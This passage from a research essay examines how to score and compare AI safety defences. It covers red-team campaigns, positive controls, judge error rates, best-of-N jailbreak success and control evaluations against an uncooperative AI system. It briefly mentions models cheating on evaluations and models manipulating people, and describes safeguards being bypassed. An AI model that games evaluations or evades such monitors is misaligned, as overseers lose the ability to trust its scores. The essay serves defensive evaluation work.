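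Changes like this may come every few months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the faster rate, attackers can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long after three months and nearly six times as long after a year. Longer tasks don't translate directly into a higher attack success rate, but a year-old score was measured against a much weaker attacker. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as likely to be out of date.

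### Does a broken defence still deserve credit?

A failed defence may still advance the field. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't want to dismiss the techniques behind the 13 defences they broke, because some version of them may yet improve robustness. The seven defences that failed in 2018 shared a flaw, which Athalye and colleagues used to draw up a list of warning signs that later builders could check for. RobustBench's rules for admitting defences draw on the same lesson. The leaderboard's best entries descend from adversarial training, which people might have valued less if its rivals had not failed so visibly.

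But much of the credit for those lessons belongs to the people who broke the defences and worked out why they had failed. Some of the failed defences would also have left anyone who adopted them worse off. Tramèr and colleagues found that when builders combined a defence with adversarial training, the combination often protected the classifier less well than adversarial training alone.

Builders most deserve credit for making the re-test possible. A builder who states a precise threat model, gives an exact figure and releases the code has contributed something even if the figure turns out to be wrong. Four of the nine defences from 2018 had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper. By 2020, the builders of all 13 defences had published their code or supplied it on request. Outsiders can easily check whether a builder has done these things. Whether a failed idea was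 fruitful often remains a matter of opinion for years, and it shouldn't affect the score a company consults when choosing a defence.

### A date, an attacker and a re-test rule

A builder can word a score so that it never becomes false. "Defence B stops 94% of attacks" may be wrong next month. But if the builder reports that in December 2026 a red team with full knowledge of B, 200 hours and the best public AI models succeeded in 30 of 500 attempts, that will still be true in ten years, just as a breaker's demonstration would be, and the builder can keep the credit for it. Over time, though, the score stops being a useful guide to how well B currently works.

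Other fields treat expiry as normal. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which an approval lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. The paper found no AI governance document that states when its own claims expire, and it recommends giving claims both a time limit and a list of events that end them early.

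*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes code. The safety claim lasts three months and applies to one version of the model with one set of permissions. If the version or the permissions change, the developer must repeat the evaluation before the agent may add code to the product again. *R-BED* (2026) reduces the work of following such rules by matching the response to the size of the change. A small change might need only a note in the records, while a larger one needs a person's review or a new test.

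*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a safety case remains valid. Google DeepMind is working on abilities that could undermine its safety case, so the review also recommends that the company say what behaviour would show that the argument no longer holds.

Most of these rules respond to a change in the system under test. The image defences lost their scores without changing at all, so a rule for defences must also respond to changes in the attackers. For defence B, it might look like this:

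| The score states | Example | Re-test when |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2026 | Six months have passed |
| Version | Defence B 1.0, guarding a named version of an AI model | The defence or the model changes |
| Attacker's strength | 200 hours, full knowledge of B, named versions of AI models | A stronger model comes out, or somebody beats a similar defence |

The exact version of the attacking model matters because versions with the same name can differ in ability. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and a later version became the first to complete both of the hacking ranges AISI was using at the time. The defended model can change too. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) points out that a company renting a model online doesn't control it, since the provider can replace it without notice.

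The six-month re-test interval is a judgement, and a defence against very serious harm would need a shorter one. If a defence isn't re-tested in time, its score should change to "not tested against current attackers" rather than zero, because nobody has shown that the defence fails.

Frequent re-tests would have been impractical when each one took weeks of an expert's time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. By March 2025, the AI agents tested in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) could break 13% to 21% of real published image defences unaided, and current models are far more capable. *Claudini* (2026) argues that any new defence should now be tested, at a minimum, against attacks by automated AI researchers. The organisers of a leaderboard could run such attacks on every entry whenever a stronger model appeared, and have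 human experts test only the defences that survived.

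## How much does a failed attack prove?

When no attack succeeds in a test, the builder may have made a good defence, or the breakers may only have run out of ideas. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), the evaluators searched for several weeks before they found any successful attacks. If they had stopped before then, the builder could have claimed credit for a stronger defence than it had made.

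A clean result deserves more credit if the red team would probably have succeeded against a weak defence. Kaur turns this idea into a calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company that may have an interest in how people value security tests. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check it with a calculator.

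### Weighing a clean result

Suppose a defence is either weak or sound. Let *q1* be the chance that a red team breaks a weak defence, and *q0* the chance that the same team breaks a sound one. The evaluators decide beforehand what counts as a break, such as an attack success rate above 5%. A sound defence may occasionally fail this test through bad luck or a judge's mistake, so *q0* needn't be zero.

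The red team fails against a weak defence with probability 1 − *q1* and against a sound one with probability 1 − *q0*. If it fails in *n* independent campaigns, the evidence is the ratio of the chances of that happening in the two cases:

*likelihood ratio* = [(1 − *q1*) / (1 − *q0*)]^*n*

Multiplying the ratio by the current odds that the defence is weak gives the updated odds. If the red team breaks 90% of weak defences and 10% of sound ones, the ratio for one clean campaign is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. For someone who starts with even odds, one clean campaign lowers the odds that the defence is weak from 1:1 to 1:9 (a probability of 10%). A second lowers them to 1:81 (about 1.2%), and a third to 1:729 (about 0.14%).

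Kaur measures this evidence in bits. Each bit halves the odds, so three bits cut them to an eighth and 3.17 bits cut them to a ninth. Bits from independent campaigns can be added together.

Now suppose that a different red team also breaks 90% of weak defences but breaks 85% of sound ones. One clean campaign from this team gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, which is 0.58 bits. Five give 2.92 bits, less than a single clean campaign from the first team. The two teams have the same record against weak defences, but the second team's failures say little about which kind of defence it faced. If *q1* and *q0* were both 90%, a clean result would carry no evidence at all. (A caption in the paper puts the difference between two such teams at two orders of magnitude. By its own formula, the first team's campaigns are worth about five times as much each.)

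The second team would also be a poor choice for an honest builder, because a sound defence would survive five of that team's campaigns only about once in 13,000 tries. The same defence would survive three of the first team's campaigns 73% of the time.

A test can be equally uninformative because *q1* is too low. OpenAI reports that the best automated attack it found against its GPT-5.6 models succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after the company added safeguards. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop that attack, but a defence that stopped only that attack would pass the same test.

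### Why a whole campaign is one trial

In an adaptive attack, the red team uses each failure to plan its next attempt. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts by one expert as a single trial, because the formula applies only to independent trials. An expert who has misunderstood the defence may fail a hundred times for the same reason. Counting them as a hundred trials by the first red team would give odds of about 10^95 to 1 that the defence is sound, which is more confidence than a hundred failures by anyone could justify.

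A second trial requires a different attacker to start from the beginning without shared notes. Even then, two teams that have read the same papers may overlook the same weakness. In the extreme case, if every failed team fails for the same reason, five failed campaigns provide 3.17 bits in total instead of 15.85.

In the earlier example, the 500 attempts against defence B can therefore count as 500 trials of one strategy, but the search for that strategy is only one trial of the team's ability to find a good one.

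Fixed sets of test prompts have a similar problem, because they often contain many prompts written from one template. If each template produces *m* prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then *n* prompts provide roughly as much information as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

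Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found harmful replies to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful reply, but not the chance that a single reply, which is what a user receives, is harmful.

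### Measuring the red team first

Evaluators can't measure *q1* from a clean result. They need the red team to first attack a positive control, which is a defence known to be weak. If the team breaks nine out of ten such defences, *q1* is probably near 90%. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

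AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for models cheating in its evaluations. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many cases the monitor misses. Since the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

Ten positive controls are too few to measure *q1* precisely. If a team breaks nine of them, the 95% interval for *q1* runs from about 60% to 98%. If the team also attacked ten sound defences and broke one, the interval for *q0* would run from about 2% to 40%. One clean campaign would then provide between about 0.6 bits of evidence, at the pessimistic end of both intervals, and 5.8 bits, at the optimistic end. Measuring the red team well could therefore take more work than using it to test a defence, but the evaluators could reuse the measurements for many defences if the team's skill didn't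 change much in the meantime.

A large test from July 2026 shows what positive controls can and can't do. It tested safeguards against people who misuse AI models, not against an uncooperative AI system, but the logic is the same. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 attacks against four leading models. They drew 1,000 at random from a large pool of combinations, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. An attack counted as successful if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 succeeded against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

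The first two models were in effect positive controls. Their results showed that the attacks could defeat a real company's safeguards, so the clean results for the other two are stronger evidence than they would be alone.

OpenAI says that AISI found general-purpose ways past the cybersecurity safeguards of the GPT-5.6 models in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. AISI had information that real attackers lack, including the reasoning of the AI system that checks for dangerous replies. OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

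The fixes may explain part of the difference between the two results. The other likely reason is that Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to their target, because these take too many resources to run at that scale. They say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security. Grok and Gemini had weaknesses that fixed attacks could find, so success against them measures *q1* only for that kind of weakness. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern in two models that had clean results in the leaderboard's tests. Almost all fixed attacks on them failed, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

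A good positive control should therefore have a weakness that the defence under test might share, and it shouldn't be much easier to break. Evidence for the second requirement comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, whose data the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round. So a red team that has only beaten easy targets has shown little about how it would do against hard ones.

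The image defences that failed their re-tests can serve as such controls. They had real weaknesses that their builders had missed, which makes them more realistic than defences with planted flaws, but a well-read red team will know how they failed. An unpatched copy of the safeguards that AISI broke in 2026 would be better, if the red team hadn't seen AISI's reports.

The judge also affects *q1*, because a successful attack that the judge misses looks like a failure. Timm and colleagues had human reviewers label 600 replies and compared the labels with their automatic judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If it missed harmful replies evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, which is below the 75% needed to count. These misses probably didn't create the clean results, though.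 The sample included 200 random replies from earlier models by the same two companies, and the reviewers found no successful attack among them.

Evaluators can also mistake a broken test for a strong defence. As *GreyZone* (2026) points out, an attack that never reached its target, or a run that timed out, doesn't show that the target resisted. Evaluators should report such runs separately and leave them out of the clean total.

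### What 520 failures can rule out

Sometimes evaluators have already chosen an attack, or a fixed set of prompts, and want to know how often it causes harm. Suppose they make 520 independent attempts, the number of prompts in a widely used test set called AdvBench, and none causes harm. If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^520, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts, gives nearly the same answer.

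Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts. The evaluators need about 3,000 clean attempts for a limit of 0.1%, about 30,000 for 0.01% and about 300,000 for 0.001%.

Even if only a small share of attacks can work, that can still be a large number of attacks. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random attacks from a pool of more than 100 million combinations. No successes in 1,000 tries means, with 95% confidence, that less than about 0.3% of the pool works, so about 300,000 attacks in a pool of 100 million could still succeed.

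Timm and colleagues also use their clean results to estimate, with 95% confidence, that finding a working attack, if one exists, would cost an attacker at least $14,200. In the subject areas where Grok 4.5 failed, the estimates were between $102 and $206. The $14,200 is best read as an average, since a lucky attacker might succeed early. It also assumes that the attacker uses the same tools and pool, so someone with a better method might pay less.

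### When a clean result outweighs a harm

Kaur shows that repeated failures to find a harm can be at least as strong evidence as one observed harm, contrary to common sense. The calculation compares the hypothesis that a system has a certain harm rate with the hypothesis that it has half that rate. The table gives the strength of the evidence from 520 independent attempts and which hypothesis each result favors.

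| Higher rate considered | No harms in 520 attempts | Exactly one harm in 520 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

At a harm rate of 1%, 520 attempts should produce about five harms, and at 0.5% they should produce two or three. Seeing none favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Seeing one also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because one is fewer than expected at either rate. Both results are therefore evidence for the lower rate, though seeing none is stronger evidence.

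As harms become rarer, a single harm starts to count against the system. With 520 attempts, one harm favours neither rate when the higher one is about 0.27%. When the higher rate is below that, one harm is evidence for it. Below about 0.13%, one harm is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 0.01%, a clean result provides almost no evidence, since 520 attempts would probably produce no harm under either hypothesis. One harm then provides almost one bit of evidence, because it is about twice as likely if the rate is twice as high.

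The 0.13% crossing point depends on the number of attempts. For these hypotheses it is about 0.69 divided by that number, so with 100,000 attempts it falls to about 0.0007%.

These figures all concern how often a system fails. Whether it can fail at all is a separate question, and one reproduced break settles it. A clean result is little evidence that a system can never fail, because a system that fails once in a million attempts will nearly always pass a test of 520 attempts.

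A builder's clean result can be strong evidence against common failures, sometimes stronger than the evidence a breaker gets from a single harm. The breaker still has the stronger evidence when failures are very rare. This matters because the harms people fear most from an uncooperative AI system need to happen only once.

A skilled red team can reduce this disadvantage by searching for the unusual conditions in which a defence fails, rather than waiting for them to appear by chance. In Kaur's comparison, one clean campaign by the first red team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed set when the choice is between a harm rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%.

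### What the builder can buy

Someone deciding whether to rely on a defence can work out how much evidence to ask for. Suppose that relying on a weak defence would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a sound one, and that the defence is initially as likely to be weak as sound. The likelihood ratio then has to be 1/100 or lower. Three clean campaigns by the first red team are enough. If each takes 200 hours, that is 600 hours of skilled work, plus the work of measuring the team. Kaur calculates that meeting the same standard with a fixed set of prompts takes 915 clean results for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

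This gives builders something close to the verifiable credit they lack. The builder states the number of campaigns and the measured values of *q1* and *q0*, and anyone can do the multiplication. A sceptic can challenge the measurements by running more controls.

The weak point is *q0*, because measuring it directly requires a defence known to be sound. The certified image classifiers described earlier come close for one narrow threat, but control evaluations have no equivalent. If evaluators know only that *q1* is 90%, a clean campaign could provide anywhere from 0 bits of evidence, if *q0* is also 90%, to 3.32 bits, if *q0* is zero. Kaur reasonably suggests using a cautious upper limit for *q0*, which gives a minimum value for the evidence, but someone still has to justify that limit.

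Part of the difficulty is deciding what "sound" means. If a sound defence is one that nobody can ever break, then *q0* is the rate of false alarms, which evaluators can estimate by checking the judge. But such defences may not exist. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), an AISI researcher reported that AISI's red team had broken every system it had tested. If that continues, a clean result would mean only that the red team had stopped too soon.

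A more practical definition counts a defence as sound if it holds for long enough to be useful. Davies also reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A two-hour campaign would probably tell those models apart, but a two-week campaign would probably break them all. More red-team effort therefore raises *q0* as well as *q1*. Evaluators should set the length of a campaign by how long the defence needs to hold.

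### Who measures the red team?

A builder who hires the red team has a reason to choose a weak one. Positive controls help, but the builder can still mislead people by reporting results selectively. Suppose a builder with a weak defence privately commissions ten independent campaigns, each with a 90% chance of breaking it. There is a 65% chance that at least one fails, and the builder could publish only that one. To prevent this, builders should register every campaign before it starts. Kaur similarly recommends that evaluators announce their plans and criteria in advance.

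Even a capable red team can face subtle pressure to go easy on a defence. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who test generative AI, found that companies often bring in the red team when development is nearly finished and changes are expensive. One person said of the company, "They want the blue team to win." A team in that position might try harder to break a positive control than to break the company's new product. Evaluators could guard against this by giving the team several defences without revealing which are the controls.

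Outside testers have mixed incentives too. OpenAI had four private organisations test the GPT-5.6 safeguards over more than a month, and says it has worked with such testers through many launches. The testers' experience with earlier models probably raises *q1*. But a firm that hopes to be hired for the next launch may not want to delay this one.

Effort is also hard to verify. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a programme that paid people to attack safeguards for Anthropic's models. Participants reported their own hours spent developing attacks. The researchers estimated the total number of attacking queries by including only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, since others might have joined for a different purpose. This filter is sensible, but outsiders can't check the reported hours, and neither hours nor queries measure skill.

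One remedy is to have the same red team attack many builders' defences, so that each defence acts as a control for the others. In the competition that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models. If any model had withstood that many attempts, it would have been hard to put the result down to a lack of effort. Prizes may still have drawn people towards the easier targets, so the organisers would need to report the effort spent on each model.

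Independent reviewers also need to be able to check the records. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends storing the attacks, outputs, scores and times securely and showing them only to authorised auditors, so that the attacks stay private and nobody has to rely on the developer's word. There is a precedent in Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories test the security of products such as network devices. Another paper with the short title *SoK*, on how those tests go wrong, says that a laboratory's records should let a sceptical reviewer reconstruct what happened. It also says that showing a product correctly refuses something is harder than showing it works. For a clean result in a control evaluation, the records would need to include the failed attacks and the team's results on the positive controls.

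A government body such as AISI is probably best placed to hold the controls and measure red teams against them. It tests safeguards from several companies, has seen versions it knows are weak, and isn't funded by those companies. But it needs their cooperation to see how unreleased safeguards work, so it isn't completely independent.

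## When can two defences be ranked by their scores?

A well-tested score can show that a defence works, but prizes, publications and jobs usually go to whoever builds the best defence. If one builder reports an attack success rate of 2% and another reports 5%, the first has the better defence only if both rates measure the same thing, and in published AI security research they often don't.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can support the claim that one system is safer than another. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the reasoning also applies to control evaluations.

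### The quantity behind the score

In their analogy, a medical trial finds that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors use both figures to estimate survival among future patients in a wider population. If the researchers had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the comparison would be worthless however many patients they enrolled, because more patients survive two years than three on any treatment.

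An attack success rate is also an estimate, in this case of the chance that an attacker achieves a goal. That chance depends on what the evaluators count as success, which goals they have the attacker pursue and how often, and the attack conditions they set, such as the attacker's knowledge, resources and number of tries. As Kaur also points out, changing these choices changes the rate even if the system stays the same. For example, VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

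Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the two underlying quantities to be of the same kind, like two three-year survival rates. Measurement validity requires each reported number to measure its quantity accurately. A confidence interval can't establish either condition, since it accounts only for sampling variation.

### One try or the best of many

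Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success each time the red team tries it on a task. One evaluator allows a single try per task and reports a 5% attack success rate. Another allows 20 independent tries per task and counts the attack as successful if any try works. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the second evaluator reports a success rate of about 64% for the same attack on the same defence.

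Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison like this in a well-known paper, which reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 tries at getting a harmful response to each request, and the rival had one. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses would include at least one harmful response 98% of the time.

A repeat of the experiment on two sizes of the Llama 2 chat model measured how much of the new method's advantage came from extra tries. It used the same 100 harmful requests and the same 49 settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words, but collected 49 responses to each request in each setting. For the larger model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became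 more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost no chance to a small one for others, and over 49 tries a small chance per response becomes a large chance of at least one success.

They also sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had scored 88% on that model and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

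The calculation for 20 tries assumes that every task is equally easy to attack, but in practice some are much easier than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

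This unevenness can reverse a ranking. Suppose one defence always fails on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance of failing on each try at any task. With one try per task, the first scores 5% and the second 1%. With 20 tries, the first still scores 5% but the second scores 18%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed a reversal between two attack methods in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The method that was weaker with one try was stronger by 15 tries. They model how the chance of success varies between requests, and use 100 tries per request to predict the result of 1,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method.

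Even evaluators who allow the same number of attempts may count successes differently. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment of a browser test and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. The 63% reported by The Decoder is the chance that at least one attempt in 100 works. The tests also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show the effect of counting alone.

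Two defences can be ranked by their control evaluation scores only if both scores count the attacker's attempts in the same way. The right way to count them depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the company would notice the first failure and shut the AI system down, the attacker's success rate on a single try is the relevant score. If failures usually go unnoticed, the attacker's best result from many tries is closer to the real risk.

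### When the judge makes mistakes

Two scores can estimate the same kind of quantity and still be wrong. Suppose a defence lets 1% of attacks cause harm, and an automatic judge catches 90% of harmful outcomes but wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The measured rate is:

0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% ≈ 3.9%

More than three-quarters of the flagged attacks did no harm. A defence that let through twice as many harmful attacks would score about 4.7%, so halving the number of harmful attacks that get through improves the score by less than a fifth.

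*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of outcomes, using the labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, and correcting the score. In this example, the evaluators would subtract 3 percentage points from the measured rate and divide by 0.87, the difference between the judge's 90% detection rate and its 3% false-alarm rate. This recovers the true rate of 1%. But when harm is rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If that rate is really 3.5%, the same correction gives 1.6%. With 500 attempts and about 20 flags, people could check every flagged outcome and would then only need to estimate the missed harms.

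Allowing many tries makes false alarms worse. With 20 tries per task and a 3% false-alarm rate, a perfect defence would appear to fail on 46% of tasks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a case where the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

If the judge missed harm and raised false alarms at the same rates for every defence, its scores would usually rank them correctly. However, Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems and still give them different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of outcomes for each. Its estimated attack success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it misses more harm in the first and raises more false alarms in the second. Something similar could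 happen with defences, since one that blocks an action outright is probably easier to judge than one that lets an altered version through.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attack methods on three small models. One method came first, at 96.0%, when the judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request.

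Evaluators should publish the judge's error rates separately for each defence. Timm and colleagues report them by model. Their judge missed 24.7% of harmful replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% from Grok 4.3, a difference too small to explain a large gap between the two models' scores. The judge missed 33% of harmful replies in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so comparing safeguards across subjects is riskier.

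The scoring rule may also include something that readers don't expect. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited a benchmark in which programs defend a simulated company network. Two leading defenders were about 51 points apart. About 40 of those points came from a penalty that the benchmark's published reward tables don't list, one point each time a defender orders a machine restored. The penalty may be sensible, since restores disrupt work, but a reader would naturally assume that the gap showed which defender was better at limiting the damage from attacks.

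### Should every defence face the same attack?

Adversarial scoring has a further difficulty that medical trials don't. If the red team adapts its attack to each defence, a difference in scores may reflect only how good each attack was. Using the same attack on every defence makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the test is then no longer adaptive.

A fixed set of attacks at least gives results that others can reproduce. Timm and colleagues used the same attacks on every model, and Grok 4.5 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro against both the random attacks and the expert-chosen ones. But the size of the gap depended on how the attacks were chosen. The random attacks succeeded 63 times against Grok and 18 times against Gemini, a ratio of 3.5, while the ratio for the expert-chosen attacks was 1.7. The fixed attacks couldn't rank the two strongest models, because no attack succeeded against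 either.

A shared set of attacks can also favour one defence by accident. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks in a large contest also worked on other models. Attacks collected against one defence may therefore miss much of what would beat another.

Chouldechova and colleagues' framework doesn't require identical tests for a comparison. They give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different tests based on one definition. Evaluators can similarly let the attacks differ but hold constant the process that produces them. They would then compare the highest success rate that a red team of a stated skill reaches against each defence with stated resources. This makes the comparison coherent, but evaluators still have to measure that rate well.

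### Equal budgets

The simplest way to hold the process constant is to give the red team the same budget for each defence. The evaluators first have to choose a unit for that budget. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for this kind of research, records queries, elapsed time and computation separately, since an attack may use little of one and a lot of another. Human red teams also need a limit on working hours.

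The attacker's budget can affect the ranking. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack method led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many responses each could use and how one of them searched. Evaluators should therefore compare defences at several budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does this for image classifiers by assembling a group of attacks that comes as close as possible to the best known results for any given number of queries.

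Builders who run the comparison themselves can also favour their own defence by tuning it carefully while leaving a rival's at its default settings. *SoK*, a paper on defences against hidden triggers planted in AI models, recommends putting equal effort into tuning each defence.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good attacks. A team that has spent years breaking one type of defence will find better attacks in 200 hours against that type than against an unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar defence can score higher without being stronger.

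### Several teams for each defence

Using several independent red teams reduces this problem, provided that each team attacks every defence. In the following invented results, three teams attack defences C and D with equal budgets:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success against C | 8% | 14% | 30% |
| Attack success against D | 4% | 8% | 18% |

Every team finds D harder to beat. But if Team 1 had attacked only C and Team 3 only D, C would have ranked higher, with 8% against D's 18%. Builders who each hire their own red team create this problem, even if all the teams are honest.

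The teams should attack the defences in different orders, because whatever they learn from the first may help with the second. The evaluators should also publish each team's result, since an average would hide a team that found D easier to attack than C. With a single attacker, nobody can tell whether the ranking depends on that attacker. *ACEA* (2026), which describes a platform for matches between red and blue teams, has this weakness in its main results.

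The drawback is cost. Three teams working 200 hours on each of ten defences would need 6,000 hours.

### Rating both sides together

Chess organisations rank players who have never met by using their results against other people. The same method could rank defences when no red team has time to attack them all. The Elo system gives every player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. For a red team and a defence:

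*chance that the attack succeeds* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*defence's rating* − *red team's rating*) / 400))

A defence rated 400 points above a red team should lose to it one time in 11. In the table above, every team's odds of success against D are about half its odds against C, which puts D about 120 points above C. If a fourth team attacked only C and succeeded 20% of the time, its predicted success rate against D would be about 11%.

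The two players can be of different kinds. *RankJudge* (2026) puts AI judges and the items they judge on one scale, treating each correct verdict as a win for the judge. Collecting enough data on attackers and defences is also feasible, at least when AI systems do the attacking. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models.

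The main weakness is that one number per player can't describe specialists, who do unusually well against particular opponents. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) notes that the underlying model assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will tend to beat C. It cites a study in which the model poorly fitted the results of about 200 chess programs. Specialisation is probably more common in security, where a team may know one trick that defeats one type of defence. If the fourth team had such a trick against D, the 11% prediction could be far too low.

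Like the scoring rule in the SaTML contest, a rating rewards good results against the whole field, so a defence that always loses to one excellent team can still rank high. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) points out that only differences between ratings are meaningful. A high rating alone therefore doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

When there are only a handful of defences, having a few teams attack all of them with equal budgets seems better than using ratings. Ratings become useful when there are too many defences for each team to attack them all, but evaluators should publish each defence's worst result alongside its rating.

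### What a paper has to report

Many published comparisons don't report enough information to rank the defences. Rice and colleagues examined five sets of published results on their benchmark and looked for the exact version of each defender, the sampling and spread of the scores, the scoring criterion and the attacker. None of the five stated all four. Chouldechova and colleagues write that researchers often can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards unless somebody kept detailed records.

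Before anyone can rank a defence against others, its paper should report:

- the exact versions of the defence, the AI model it guards and the testbed;
- the definition of harm, and whether the score counts attempts, tasks or whole campaigns;
- the attack success rate at one try and at several larger numbers of tries, with intervals;
- who attacked, what they knew, and the hours, queries and computation they spent on each defence in the comparison;
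- each red team's results against this defence and against a shared baseline;
- the judge's rates of missed harms and false alarms for each defence, based on human labels;
- usefulness, measured on the same tasks for every defence;
- a record of every attempt, open at least to independent auditors, so that they can recalculate the score under a different rule.

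## What must hold for a good score to mean a safe deployment?

A company choosing a defence needs to know which one did best in a fair test and whether that result will hold once the defence is deployed. Suppose a red team succeeded in 2% of its attempts against a defence. The company can rely on that figure only if real use is no harder on the defence than the test was.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which outlines a safety case for AI systems that might manipulate people, divides this assumption into parts. The defence must work at least as well in deployment as in the test. The red team must be at least as capable as the AI system it stands for. The company also needs a margin of safety in case conditions change. For control evaluations in general, a fuller list would be:

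| Assumption | What would show it false |
|---|---|
| The red team attacks at least as well as the AI system it stands for | An AI system of similar ability finds a successful attack that the red team missed |
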